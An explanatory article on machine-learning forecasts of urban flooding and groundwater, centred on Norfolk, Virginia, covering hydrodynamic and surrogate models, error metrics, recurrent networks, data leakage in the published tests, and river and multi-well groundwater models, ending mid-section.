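# Machine learning forecasts of city flooding and groundwater: how they work, how far their data can be trusted, and what safe use in critical infrastructure requires

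## Why city streets flood, and what a learned model adds

Urban flood forecasting predicts where, when and how deeply water will cover a city's streets. Engineers have long done this with simulations based on the physics of flow. More recently, researchers have trained machine learning models to do the same, using records of past storms, simulation output, or reports from residents and drivers. A learned model can return a forecast in seconds. Whether a city can safely act on it depends on the data behind the model, how its makers tested it, and what the city plans to use the forecast for.

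### How rain, tide and groundwater flood a street

Rain that lands on a city either soaks into the soil or runs over the surface to a drain. A street floods when water arrives faster than the soil and drains together can take it. Paving keeps rain from reaching much of the soil. *Modeling the Combined Impact of Rainfall and Storm Tide on Coastal Cities* (Shen, Tahvildari and colleagues, 2021) simulated an area of Norfolk, Virginia, that is 41% hard surface.

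The remaining soil may already be full of water. Rain can soak only into the pores above the groundwater table, the level below which the ground is saturated. In low coastal cities the table lies close to the surface, and a storm raises it as rain seeps down and the tide pushes in from the shore. That leaves less room for later rain, so more of it runs to the drains, as *Forecasting Groundwater Table in a Flood Prone Coastal City* (Bowes, Sadler and colleagues, 2019) explains. The study had readings from seven shallow wells in Norfolk for 2010 to 2018. At one well, 32 m from tidal water, the highest reading was about 24 cm above the land surface.

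High tides also reduce how much rainwater a coastal city's storm drains can carry. The drains empty into a river or bay, and when the tide rises above the outlet, seawater enters the pipe and leaves less room for rainwater. In 2020 Norfolk put 25 sensors in pipes in flood-prone areas to measure this. Tidal water had cut the drains' capacity by half in some places, according to Route Fifty's *Sensors Show How Rising Seas are Inundating One City’s Stormwater System* (2021). If the tide rises high enough, seawater comes up through the street drains even without rain.

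On 4 August 2026, slow-moving thunderstorms dropped as much as 6.11 inches (155 mm) of rain on Norfolk's Ghent neighbourhood, most of it within two and a half hours, while high tide stood about half a foot above normal. WTKR's *Why Norfolk flooded so quickly Tuesday* (2026) gives those figures and reports that the streets flooded even though, according to the city, every pump station kept working. The journalist Jim Morrison reported that the tide had already filled pipes halfway or more, up to a mile inland, before the rain began, and that many of the flooded streets run over creeks that earlier generations had filled in. The airport recorded only 1.22 inches of rain, about a fifth of Ghent's maximum, so its gauge was a poor guide to the rainfall there.

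### Norfolk, Virginia

Several of the best documented cases of learned flood models come from Norfolk, partly because it floods often and has unusually good records. The city covers 171 square km at an average elevation of 3.2 m, with 232 km of shoreline and almost 250,000 people, according to Bowes and colleagues. It has one of the largest commercial ports in the United States and the world's largest naval base.

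In Norfolk, Virginia, the sea is rising and the land is sinking. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, estimates that the sea rose 4.84 mm a year (± 0.21) relative to the land between 1927 and 2024 at Sewells Point, the city's long-running tide gauge. The public broadcaster WHRO (2025) reported a rise of about 5.6 mm a year over the latest five years for the wider Hampton Roads region. Sources disagree on how much of the relative rise comes from sinking land. Physics Today attributed about 20 cm of the 46 cm rise over a century to the global sea and the rest to sinking land, caused mainly by groundwater pumping, whereas WHRO described the land as sinking twice as fast as the sea rises. The split matters little for a street forecast because the tide gauge measures the combined effect.

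Both heavy rain and storm-driven tides flood the city. Heavy rain stranded cars again on 6 November 2026, and some residents walked through waist-high water (Washington, 2026, *'We're about to drown'*). Three weeks later a nor'easter, a coastal storm with strong north-east winds, drove the tide to 7.59 feet (2.31 m), the fourth-highest level on record. That storm led to 39 rescues and briefly knocked out a generator at a pump station (Saunders, 2026, *Norfolk still cleaning up from Thanksgiving nor'easter*). A model trained only on floods from heavy rain might have been of little use in the second storm.

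### What a hydrodynamic model computes

A hydrodynamic model simulates how water moves over land and through pipes. The one that researchers use for Norfolk, TUFLOW, divides the land into a grid of small cells and keeps an account of the water in each. In simplified form the account is

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial t} = r - d - \nabla \cdot (h\mathbf{u}),$$

where $h$ is the depth of water, $r$ the rate of rainfall, $d$ the rate at which drains take water away (negative when they spill it back), and the last term the net flow to neighbouring cells at velocity $\mathbf{u}$. A second equation, for momentum, gives the velocity from the slope of the water surface and the friction of the ground. A linked calculation follows the water through the pipes. The program repeats all this for every cell at every time step, and smaller cells require shorter steps, so a sharper map costs more on both counts.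 One storm in Norfolk takes TUFLOW four to six hours, according to PreventionWeb's *Rolling in the deep*.

The simulation also needs the size, slope and depth of the pipes, which old cities do not fully know. Shen and colleagues started with 9,087 pipe sections, more than half of them from before 1950 and about 2,000 from before 1920. They dropped pipes narrower than 15 inches, filled gaps in the records of major pipes using the pipes on either side, and kept 6,213 sections. They also left out water soaking into the ground, on the basis that the groundwater table can reach the surface in the storms that matter. That is reasonable for a large storm on wet ground, but it would overstate the runoff from a moderate storm after a dry month.

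This detail is worth including. Shen and colleagues compared their simulation with the "bathtub" method, which floods all land below a given water level. For a ten-year storm tide (one with a 10% chance in any year) at the 2020 sea level, the bathtub method overstated flooding near the shore by 9.5% and understated it inland by 9.0%, largely because it leaves out the pipes that the tide can flow back through.

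The simulation still covers underpasses poorly. Shen and colleagues did not model them in detail, and *A comparison of machine learning surrogate models of street-scale flooding in Norfolk* (McSpadden, Roy and colleagues, 2023) removed them from its data because TUFLOW lacked sufficient information on their pump stations. Yet WVTF's *Norfolk mechanics handle surge in car damage after widespread flooding* (2026) reports that underpasses were filling with water on 4 August 2026.

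### Learning from past storms instead

A learned model estimates water levels from past cases instead of solving the equations of flow. Each case pairs conditions such as rain, tide and elevation with the water level that followed, and training adjusts the model until its outputs come close to those levels. The levels can come from instruments, as with the well readings that Bowes and colleagues used. Measurements suit groundwater because buried creeks, roadbeds, foundations and pipes make the ground under a city very hard to represent in a simulation. The levels can also come from a simulation, in which case engineers call the learned model a surrogate model. McSpadden and colleagues trained surrogates on TUFLOW's output for 16,923 street segments in Norfolk, each 50 m long. The surrogates ran in 11 seconds.

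The detailed simulation takes hours to run, but not every physics-based model does. WTKR reported that Norfolk's public flood alerts come from hydrodynamic models that run continuously on rainfall and tide data. A surrogate therefore has to offer more than speed, such as detail that a faster simulation leaves out or the chance to try many versions of a coming storm.

The Norfolk work repeatedly uses two kinds of learned model, the plain recurrent network and the LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network reads a time series step by step and carries forward a set of numbers summarising the earlier steps, so its forecast for four o'clock can depend on rain that fell at noon. Plain recurrent networks tend to lose early information over long series. The LSTM is a variant that uses gates to control what it keeps.

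A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than 20 mm of rain fell in the past hour and whether the street's elevation is below 2 m. Each path ends in a prediction, usually the average water depth of the training cases that followed it. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees.

A model can fit its training data closely and still fail on a new storm. Researchers therefore hold back some cases, the test data, and measure the model's error on those. For floods, they should hold back whole storms, because neighbouring hours of the same storm are nearly identical. McSpadden and colleagues trained their model on twelve storms and tested it on four others, all from 2016 to 2018.

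Even a clean test shows only how a model performs on the kind of storm it includes. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and the Norfolk storms contain a small one. Heavier hourly rain went with slightly higher tides in the training storms (a correlation of 0.15) but slightly lower tides in the test storms (−0.14). Both correlations are weak, and the models handled the change. The amounts of rain differ more. By the measure McSpadden and colleagues tabulate, the wettest test storm brought less than a third of the rain of the wettest training storm, so the test gives little idea of how the models would perform in a cloudburst like that of August 2026. The training data also contain few deep floods, and PreventionWeb reports that the networks' precision fell at middle and high depths.

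Shen and colleagues simulated flooding in 2070 under a high sea-level scenario and found that an ordinary high tide, with no rain or storm, would flood 11% of the land in their study area. In 2020, it took a fifty-year storm tide to flood 13%. Rain disrupts Norfolk's roads more than the tide does today, but in that scenario the tide would disrupt them more. A new pump or a raised road also changes which streets flood, and a model trained on earlier storms has no examples of that change.

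It is also hard to say how unusual a given storm is. The National Weather Service called the August downpour a one-in-100-year event, according to WVTF. Jessica Whitehead of Old Dominion University put it between one in 50 and one in 100, and the city, averaging several gauges, estimated one in 200. Morrison objects to all such labels because the federal rainfall estimates behind them use Virginia data last updated in 2006.

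### Average error and missed floods

Researchers usually report two averages of how far predictions miss. For $n$ streets with true depths $y_i$ and predicted depths $\hat{y}_i$, the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}.$$

Squaring gives large misses more weight, so an RMSE far above the MAE suggests a few large errors among many small ones. Recall and precision treat flooding as a yes-or-no outcome. Recall is the share of real floods that the model predicted, and precision is the share of predicted floods that were real. Both need a threshold for what counts as a flood. Shen and colleagues assume that a road closes at 30 cm of water, roughly the height of the air intake on most cars.

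Take an invented case of ten street segments, of which one lies under 40 cm of water and nine are dry.

| | True depth | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | 40 cm | 10 cm | 40 cm |
| Segment 2 | 0 cm | 0 cm | 35 cm |
| Segments 3 to 10 | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| MAE | | 3.0 cm | 3.5 cm |
| RMSE | | 9.5 cm | 11.1 cm |
| Recall | | 0 | 1 |
| Precision | | undefined | 0.5 |

Model A has the lower error by both averages, but it misses the only flooded street. Its precision is undefined because it predicts no floods. Model B finds the flood but raises one false alarm, and most drivers would prefer it. The dry streets lower Model A's average error, and real flood maps have a higher proportion of dry cells, typically about 95%, according to D'Costa, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Physics-Informed CNN-LSTM for Street-Scale Urban Flood Prediction*.

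A score also depends on the ground truth, which for a surrogate is usually another model's output. McSpadden and colleagues report an average error below 5 cm, but they measured it against TUFLOW's output rather than observed flooding. Shen and colleagues checked their TUFLOW simulation against drone footage taken the day after Hurricane Matthew peaked in Norfolk in 2016. Across three areas, precision ranged from 0.71 to 0.92 and recall from 0.66 to 0.84. In the area with the lowest recall, the simulation missed about a third of the flooded ground, and a surrogate that reproduced it perfectly would miss the same ground. However, the researchers had to estimate part of the flood's outline there from terrain data.

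### What a city does with a forecast

How good a forecast has to be depends on its use, and informing staff is the least demanding use. During the August storm, Norfolk's crews cleared clogged drains and monitored the pump stations, and a forecast could help a supervisor decide where to send them. If the forecast is wrong, a crew drives to a dry street or reaches a flooded one late. The supervisor can also check the forecast against radar, gauges and phone calls. For this use, it is probably enough that the forecast does better than the staff's existing practice over a fair number of past storms.

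Forecasts used to warn the public or close roads must meet a higher standard. Norfolk sends its flood alerts to drivers through the navigation app Waze. A driver at night has little to check an alert against, and may well assume that a road without one is clear. A missed flood can then put a car in deep water, which may endanger the occupants and ruin the engine, at a cost of up to $10,000 according to WVTF. False alarms also do harm, because they lengthen ambulance routes and teach people to ignore the next warning. To judge whether such alerts are fit for use, the city needs recall and precision for individual roads, not just an average error for the whole city. Both should be measured against observed water, at the depth that stops a car, in storms that were not used to train the model.

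Using a forecast to move gates and pumps requires the most care, because moving them changes where the water goes. In Norfolk, WTKR reported that crews kept the flood gates closed through a run of high tides. A closed gate holds back the sea but can also trap rain on the landward side, so acting on a wrong forecast may flood a neighbourhood that would otherwise have stayed dry. If software moves the gate by itself, no supervisor can catch the error first. Past data are also less reliable here, because they record what the water did when the gates were run the old way. A good score on past storms is not enough. The operator also needs to test the forecast and controls together, including in storms where a gauge fails or a pump station loses power, and to have a safe setting to fall back on when that happens.

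## Forecasting the groundwater table in Norfolk with recurrent networks

A groundwater forecast helps a city estimate how much more rain its soil can absorb. Bowes and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks and LSTMs to forecast Norfolk's groundwater table up to 18 hours ahead. With observed rain and tide for the forecast period as inputs, the root mean square error (RMSE) was 0.09 m for the LSTMs and 0.14 m for the plain networks. A working system, however, has only forecasts of rain and tide. With those forecasts as inputs, the RMSE was 0.66 m for networks trained on the continuous record and 0.07 m for networks trained only on storms.

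### Seven wells, 18 hours ahead

The Hampton Roads Sanitation District, the regional sewage utility, supplied well levels and rainfall data from its own gauges. Sea levels came from the gauge at Sewells Point. The researchers removed implausible well readings, converted the 2010 to 2018 record to hourly values and dropped hours with missing data.

The wells respond to rain very differently. During Tropical Storm Julia in September 2016, the level at one well jumped with the first burst of rain, while at another it rose slightly and gradually. Bowes and colleagues trained separate networks for each well. To decide how much history to include, they shifted the rainfall record against the well record until the two lined up best. The best lag, $\delta$, ranged from 25 to 59 hours. Sea level had a clear lag at only four wells, so they used the rainfall lag for every input.

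A forecast made at hour $t$ uses these data:

| | Hours covered |
|---|---|
| Input: groundwater level | $t-\delta$ to $t$ |
| Input: rainfall | $t-\delta$ to $t+18$ |
| Input: sea level | $t-\delta$ to $t+18$ |
| Output: groundwater level | $t+1$ to $t+18$ |

For a well with a 26-hour lag, the network takes 117 input numbers and produces 18 outputs. The inputs include rain and sea level for the 18 hours after the forecast is made, which also have to be predicted. The researchers chose 18 hours because the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a US government weather model, forecasts rain that far ahead.

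They also capped predicted levels at the ground surface, so forecasts for the well where water once stood 24 cm above ground could not reach that height. The cap probably changes the average error very little, but it prevents forecasts of how deep the water will be when groundwater floods the land.

### How the two networks carry information forward

A plain recurrent network updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, at every hour:

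$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b), \qquad y_t = V h_t + b_y.$$

Here $x_t$ holds the inputs at hour $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the hour before, and $y_t$ holds the 18 predicted levels. Training adjusts the weights in $W$, $U$ and $V$ and the offsets $b$ and $b_y$. The function $\tanh$ maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The network's only memory is the hidden state, all of which it recalculates every hour.

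Plain recurrent networks are hard to train to remember long histories. Training works backwards from each error to estimate how much every weight contributed to it, and each hour further back multiplies the estimate by another factor. If the factor is typically 0.8, fifty hours shrink the estimate to about 0.00001 of its original size, so the network learns very little from rain that fell two days ago. If the factor is 1.1, the estimate grows more than a hundredfold and training becomes unstable. Engineers call these the vanishing and exploding gradient problems. The Norfolk networks depended less on long memory than most because each hour's inputs already included at least a day of history, which may be one reason the plain networks did fairly well.

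An LSTM adds a second list of numbers, the cell state $C_t$, and controls it with three gates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
C'_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) && \text{(candidate)}\\
C_t &= f_t \circ C_{t-1} + i_t \circ C'_t && \text{(new cell state)}\\
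h_t &= o_t \circ \tanh(C_t), \qquad y_t = V h_t + b_y. &&
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\circ$ multiplies two lists number by number, so each gate acts as a set of fractions. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state to keep. The candidate is new content calculated from the current inputs, and the input gate sets how much of it to add. The output gate sets how much of the cell state passes into $h_t$ and from there into the forecast.

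The network multiplies the old cell state by the forget gate each hour, so the state can last a long time if the gate stays close to 1. A cell whose forget gate stays at 0.98 keeps 59% of its content after 26 hours and 30% after 59 hours. The training signal fades equally slowly as it travels back along the same path.

Tropical Storm Julia is an example of what the gates have to handle. Its first rain fell on 19 September, the groundwater table at one well spiked early the next day, and more rain kept it high through the 22nd. The table below uses invented values to show how a single cell responds to a simplified storm of this kind. The cell state starts at 0.10, and higher values mean wetter ground.

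| Step | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New cell state | Output gate | Output $h_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry weather | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| First downpour | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Rain stops | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| More rain | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Ground drains | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

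In the downpour, the input gate opens and the cell state jumps, but the output gate stays mostly shut because the water is still seeping down. After the rain stops, the forget gate preserves the stored value and the output gate opens, so the predicted level rises. The later rain adds to the stored value instead of replacing it. As the ground drains, the forget gate's value falls and the cell state declines. Each Norfolk LSTM had 40 to 75 such cells, and a real cell may not track anything as recognisable as wetness.

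### Good scores on observed weather

The researchers made 1,000 resampled versions of each well's record to see how much the error varied. They built each version by drawing blocks of the record at random, with replacement, then trained on the first 70% of each version and tested on the rest. They did this for both the continuous record and a set containing only storms, training 28,000 networks in total across seven wells and two types of network.

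A storm here is the period from when the groundwater table starts to rise markedly until it peaks. Each well had 149 to 307 storms, or about 18 to 37 a year, so most were ordinary wet spells.

On the continuous record, the LSTMs' RMSE was 49% lower than the plain networks' at one hour ahead, 38% lower at nine hours and 18% lower at eighteen. Part of that gap comes from one well, where the plain network's mean absolute error was 41 cm at nine hours but only 24 cm at eighteen. The researchers suspected the network's settings or a data error but could not identify the cause. At the other six wells, the nine-hour errors averaged about 6 cm for the plain networks and 4 cm for the LSTMs.

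Training and testing on storm data alone lowered the average RMSE to 0.05 m for the LSTMs and 0.10 m for the plain networks. Bowes and colleagues doubt that a difference of a few centimetres would matter much to a flood forecast, given the larger uncertainty about rain and storm surge. The LSTMs also took about three times as long to train as the plain networks.

### What happened with forecast rain and tide

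To imitate real use, the researchers kept the past observations but replaced the observed rain and sea level for the coming 18 hours with archived forecasts. They used HRRR forecasts for rain and NOAA's tide predictions for sea level, and had both for September 2016, January 2017 and May 2018.

The table below gives the LSTMs' mean absolute error, averaged here over the seven wells from the values Bowes and colleagues list for each.

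| Training data | Weather for the next 18 hours | 1 hour ahead | 9 hours | 18 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous record | Observed | 2 cm | 4 cm | 7 cm |
| Continuous record | Forecast | 38 cm | 58 cm | 86 cm |
| Storms only | Observed | 2 cm | 3 cm | 4 cm |
| Storms only | Forecast | 2 cm | 3 cm | 4 cm |

The plain networks trained on the continuous record failed in much the same way. The headline RMSEs of 0.66 m and 0.07 m appear to be averages over both types of network and all three forecast horizons.

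The test on observed weather could not have revealed this problem, because it contained no weather forecasts. In both training and testing, the networks received the actual rain and sea level for the hours they were predicting, so the test measured only how well they converted known weather into groundwater levels. The networks in *Pure and physics-guided deep learning approaches for spatio-temporal groundwater level prediction* (2026) also receive weather data up to and including the week they predict.

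Bowes and colleagues give two reasons why training on storms helped. The continuous record contains many hours without rain, which makes the link between rain and groundwater noisier and harder to learn. They also think the storm set is structured more like the forecast test data. During Tropical Storm Julia, the LSTM trained on the continuous record responded too strongly to changes in sea level.

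These reasons probably do not explain the whole failure. An error of 38 cm at one hour ahead is very large for a network that has the current water level among its inputs, especially since groundwater takes a day or more to respond fully to rain. The three forecast months also included dry periods, which the continuous record covers better than the storm set. A fault in how the test data were scaled or assembled could produce the same pattern. Running the same networks on the same three months with observed weather would be a check, but the published tests do not include it.

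An earlier abstract by the same group, dated 9 January 2019 on the preprint site Authorea, adds to the doubt. The group trained networks on data from 2010 to 2016. With forecast rain and tide from Hurricane Hermine and Tropical Storm Julia, the LSTMs had an 18-hour RMSE of 0.06 m. Nothing in the abstract indicates that the group trained only on storms. If it used the continuous record, training on dry hours cannot by itself explain the later error of 0.66 m.

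A network trained only on storms might also predict too large a rise in groundwater after a shower on dry ground. The researchers picked out storms by the rise that followed, so the training set left out rain that barely moved the water table. Another city should therefore compare storm-only training with training on the full record, using its own archived forecasts, before it discards the dry hours.

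### The same storms in training and testing

Because the researchers drew storms with replacement before dividing the data, the same storm could end up in both the training and the test set. They do not report how often this happened, but the procedure they describe allows an estimate. Suppose a well has $n$ storms and each resampled set contains $n$ draws, of which the first $0.7n$ are for training. The chance that a particular test storm is absent from the training draws is

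$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{0.7n} \approx e^{-0.7} \approx 0.50.$$

The chance that it is present is therefore $1-e^{-0.7}$, or about one half. For the 149 to 307 storms per well that Bowes and colleagues list, the exact value is between 50% and 51%. Storms differ in length, so dividing the data by hours would shift this value slightly. The same reasoning gives about one half for any hour of the continuous record. These estimates are inferences from the published description, and the code may have worked differently.

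If the inference is right, about half of the test storms were also in the network's training data. To limit memorising, the researchers randomly disconnected parts of the network during training and stopped once the error no longer fell. These standard safeguards reduce the problem but don't remove it. Both types of network had the same advantage, so the ranking of the LSTM above the plain network is more reliable than the errors in centimetres. But an LSTM has about four times as many recurrent weights as a plain network of the same size, so it may have gained more from the overlap.

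The 1,000 resamples do not make up for this because they reshuffle the same storms. Nearly all the differences between networks were statistically significant, which shows that they would appear again if those storms were reshuffled, but they might not hold in a new storm.

The forecast test has a similar weakness, because its three months fall within the 2010 to 2018 record and the published procedure does not exclude them from training. Many of the networks may therefore have been trained on data from Tropical Storm Julia, whose rainfall had an estimated return period of 100 to 200 years, before forecasting it. The test also cannot establish how well the networks forecast groundwater levels beyond their training range. The January 2019 abstract is somewhat reassuring, since the group tested on later years and found a similar error, but that result is based on only two storms.

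NOAA's tide predictions cover only the astronomical tide and leave out storm surge, the rise in sea level caused by wind and low pressure. Surge is a large part of the flood in a nor'easter like the one in November 2026. The researchers had no archived surge forecasts, and they warn that leaving out surge could make predicted groundwater levels too low.

Errors in the tide forecast did little visible harm to the LSTMs trained on storms, perhaps because these networks make little use of sea level. In another test, Bowes and colleagues removed sea level from the inputs and retrained the networks, and the average error did not change. These networks may therefore give poor warning when the sea pushes the groundwater up.

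### River models trained on weather forecasts

Researchers who forecast rivers have since measured the gap between past weather and forecast weather on a much larger scale. They usually train on reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model, and then run the trained network on forecasts. Konold, Feigl and colleagues (2026), in *BiasCast*, tried this on 451 river basins in Central Europe. They scored predictions of the next day's peak flow by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

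$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (\hat{y}_t - y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_t$ is the measured flow, $\hat{y}_t$ the predicted flow and $\bar{y}$ the average flow. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The median score fell from 0.58 to 0.33 when forecasts replaced reanalysis.

The best remedy was to include the switch from reanalysis to forecast data in training. Konold and colleagues ran an LSTM on reanalysis up to the present and then on the forecast for the coming day, so that it could learn to correct errors that begin at the switch. This raised the median to 0.63, and adding recent river flow measurements raised it to 0.71. They acknowledge that some of the gain comes from the added data and the more elaborate design. They tested forecasts only one day ahead.

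The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has built a global river model to address the same problem. Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026), in *AIFL*, describe an LSTM that predicts daily river flow for ten days from five weather variables and 203 fixed features of each basin. They first trained it on reanalysis from 1980 to 2019 for 18,588 basins, to cover as many climates and landscapes as possible. They then continued training on ECMWF's own weather forecasts from 2016 to 2019 for the 2,010 basins with suitable records. According to ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026), an account for general readers, this second stage lets the network adapt to the biases of real-time forecasts.

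The test covered 2,003 basins from January 2021 to September 2024, after the training period ended. The team had also removed 2,007 river gauges that nearly duplicated others, because near-duplicates can inflate scores. These precautions make the test much stricter than the Norfolk resampling, although it covers only rivers that were already in the training data.

The median score was 0.66 on the modified Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines how well a forecast matches the timing, variability and average volume of the flow. A perfect forecast scores 1. On 1,218 gauges that both models cover, Google's global river model did slightly better, with a median of 0.678 against 0.636.

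The second stage of training improved forecasts for some rivers and worsened them for others. It lowered the median score by 0.013 but raised the mean from 0.21 to 0.44, because some of the worst forecasts improved greatly. Scores rose by more than 0.1 in 17.7% of basins and fell by more than 0.1 in 22.7%. A city would need to know whether the forecasts for its own river got better or worse.

The evidence for using both stages is also modest. A version trained on weather forecasts alone scored 0.645, against 0.663 for the two-stage model. When Taccari and colleagues repeated the two-stage training from different random starting points, the median ranged from 0.660 to 0.674, so the benefit is only slightly larger than the variation between runs.

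AIFL's score of 0.66 is a best case for another reason. The team used weather forecasts issued one day ahead for every day of the ten-day river forecast. In real use, a river forecast made on Monday for Friday can't use the weather forecast that ECMWF will issue on Thursday. The Norfolk test on observed weather had a more serious form of the same flaw. When the team used weather forecast ten days ahead, AIFL's median score fell to 0.215. Beyond five days, the median NSE was below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average flow.

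Floods are even harder to forecast. Taccari and colleagues counted them in two ways. In the first, they compared predicted flows with flood thresholds calculated from the model's own simulated history, which allows for a model that underestimates peak flows. In the second, they compared both predicted and measured flows with thresholds from the measured record. In the table, the false alarm share is the share of predicted floods that did not happen.

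| Flood size | Recall, model's levels | False alarm share, model's levels | Recall, measured levels | False alarm share, measured levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-year | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 5-year | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| 10-year | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 20-year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |

The count is strict, because a flood predicted one day late counts as both a miss and a false alarm. Even so, the model is unsuitable for warning of rare floods. ECMWF reports zero false alarms for floods of every size up to the fifty-year level, but the table shows about 15% for the common ones. For the rarer ones, zero false alarms and zero recall suggest that the model raised no alarms at all. The paper's conclusion puts recall for fifty-year floods at one-third, but its results show zero. The researchers attribute the low predicted peaks to training on squared error, which favours moderate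 predictions over extreme ones.

Storm Henk, which flooded parts of Belgium in January 2024, is the team's main example of success. At a gauge on a small river, AIFL predicted a clear flood six days ahead, with a peak of about 50 cubic metres per second against a measured 57. By the measured record, this was closer to a five-year flood. ECMWF calls it roughly a 20-year flood, but it reached that level only on the model's own lower scale.

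AIFL's forecast of 27 December, a week before the peak, missed the flood because the weather forecast behind it contained very little rain. Training on past forecasts can correct recurring errors, such as consistently predicting too much rain in one valley, but it cannot make up for a storm that the weather model missed.

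## Forecasting groundwater in many wells at once

Bowes and colleagues trained a separate network for each of their seven wells in Norfolk. A regional water authority may monitor hundreds of wells, and it also needs forecasts for places without wells. Researchers in Germany have tried training one network on many wells. In a test on 108 German wells, a shared network was as accurate as separate networks at the wells in its training data. It was less accurate at wells left out of training, and least accurate there when the researchers also gave it descriptions of soil, geology and land cover.

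### Three kinds of network at 17 wells

A more elaborate network does not always forecast better, even at a single well. Wunsch, Liesch and Broda (2021), in *Groundwater level forecasting with artificial neural networks*, compared the LSTM with two other networks at 17 wells in the Upper Rhine valley, where aquifers (layers of ground that hold usable water) supply 80% of drinking water. They chose the wells to represent the range of behaviour in more than 1,800 records. They gave each network weekly rainfall and used an automatic search to choose whether to add temperature, humidity and a smooth yearly cycle. The records began between 1967 and 1994, and the researchers kept 2012 to 2015 for the test.

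One of the other two was a convolutional network, which slides short filters along the recent record, here three weeks wide, and combines the patterns they pick out. The other was a NARX network (nonlinear autoregressive with exogenous input), which feeds its own earlier predictions back in. In simplified form it calculates

$$\hat{y}_t = F(\hat{y}_{t-1}, \dots, \hat{y}_{t-m},\; x_t, \dots, x_{t-k}),$$

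where $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted level in week $t$, $x_t$ the weather, and $F$ a small network with one hidden layer. Groundwater usually moves slowly, so last week's prediction is a useful starting point for this week's, even though it carries last week's error along.

The table gives the median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) over the 17 wells, calculated from the per-well scores in *Supplement of Groundwater level forecasting with artificial neural networks* (Wunsch, 2021). A perfect forecast has an NSE of 1.

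| Network | Single week, weather only | Single week, with past levels | Twelve weeks, weather only | Twelve weeks, with past levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARX | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Convolutional | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| LSTM | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.61 |

The single-week tests used observed weather, as the main Norfolk test did. The twelve-week forecasts used only data from before the forecast began.

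With weather alone, NARX did best and the LSTM worst. Once the networks also received measured past levels, the single-week scores all rose above 0.9 and the differences nearly disappeared. Those high scores are less impressive than they look. Wunsch and colleagues also compared each network with a naive forecast, which assumes that the level will stay where it was last measured:

$$\text{PI} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - y_{\text{last}})^2}.$$

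This persistency index is positive only if the network beats the naive forecast. One week ahead, NARX and the convolutional network beat it at two of the 17 wells and the LSTM at one. Wunsch and colleagues conclude that the networks are of no value in this set-up. At twelve weeks, when the level has had time to change, the networks given past levels as input beat the naive forecast at 10 to 12 wells. Even then, the LSTM and the convolutional network mostly predicted rises and falls that were too small.

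The twelve-week NARX scores need checking before anyone relies on them. NARX did better at predicting twelve weeks than at predicting one, which the researchers call counter-intuitive. Its forecasts from different starting dates were also identical wherever they overlapped. A forecast for the first week of June would normally change between March and late May as more rain data came in. The researchers suspect the difference comes from the way they had to set up NARX for longer forecasts.

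### Why a small network can win

The LSTM had far more weights to fit from the same short record. For a well in Renchen, the settings that Wunsch lists imply roughly 85,000 weights for the LSTM and 1,400 for NARX, while the longest record in the study has only about 2,300 weekly values before the test period. With only weather data as input, NARX scored 0.84 at Renchen and the LSTM 0.61. NARX also uses its past predictions as inputs, whereas an LSTM has to estimate the current water level from the weather data.

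To see how much data each network needs, the researchers started with two years of training data and added earlier years one at a time. NARX improved fairly steadily, while the LSTM and the convolutional network improved sharply once they had about ten years of data (roughly 500 weekly values). Ten years is not a general rule, because when the researchers ended the training data five years earlier, the sharp improvement came after five years. The early 2000s therefore seem to have included conditions that mattered for the test period.

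The LSTM's one clear advantage was that its forecasts varied least when training started from different random weights, while NARX's varied most. To reduce the effect of this variation, the researchers trained each network ten times and used the median forecast, which takes little computation for networks this small. They also expect that LSTMs could do much better with more data than one well can supply, and pooling data from many wells is an obvious way to get it.

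### One network for 108 wells

A shared network must distinguish between wells, because the same rain can raise the groundwater table within days in gravel and over months elsewhere. In *On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models for groundwater level*, Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda (2024) gave an LSTM a year of weekly weather and combined its output with a fixed description of each well. Hydrologists call such a network "entity-aware" if it uses the descriptions to infer how a site behaves. Ideally, it would then forecast a new well in sandy soil using patterns learned from other wells in sandy soil.

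The researchers tried two kinds of description of each well. One had 18 environmental features, including soil type, land cover, distance to the nearest stream and how easily water flows through the aquifer. The other had nine features calculated from the well's past levels, such as the strength of its yearly cycle. As a check, they replaced the descriptions with random whole numbers from 0 to 9. They also trained a version with no descriptions.

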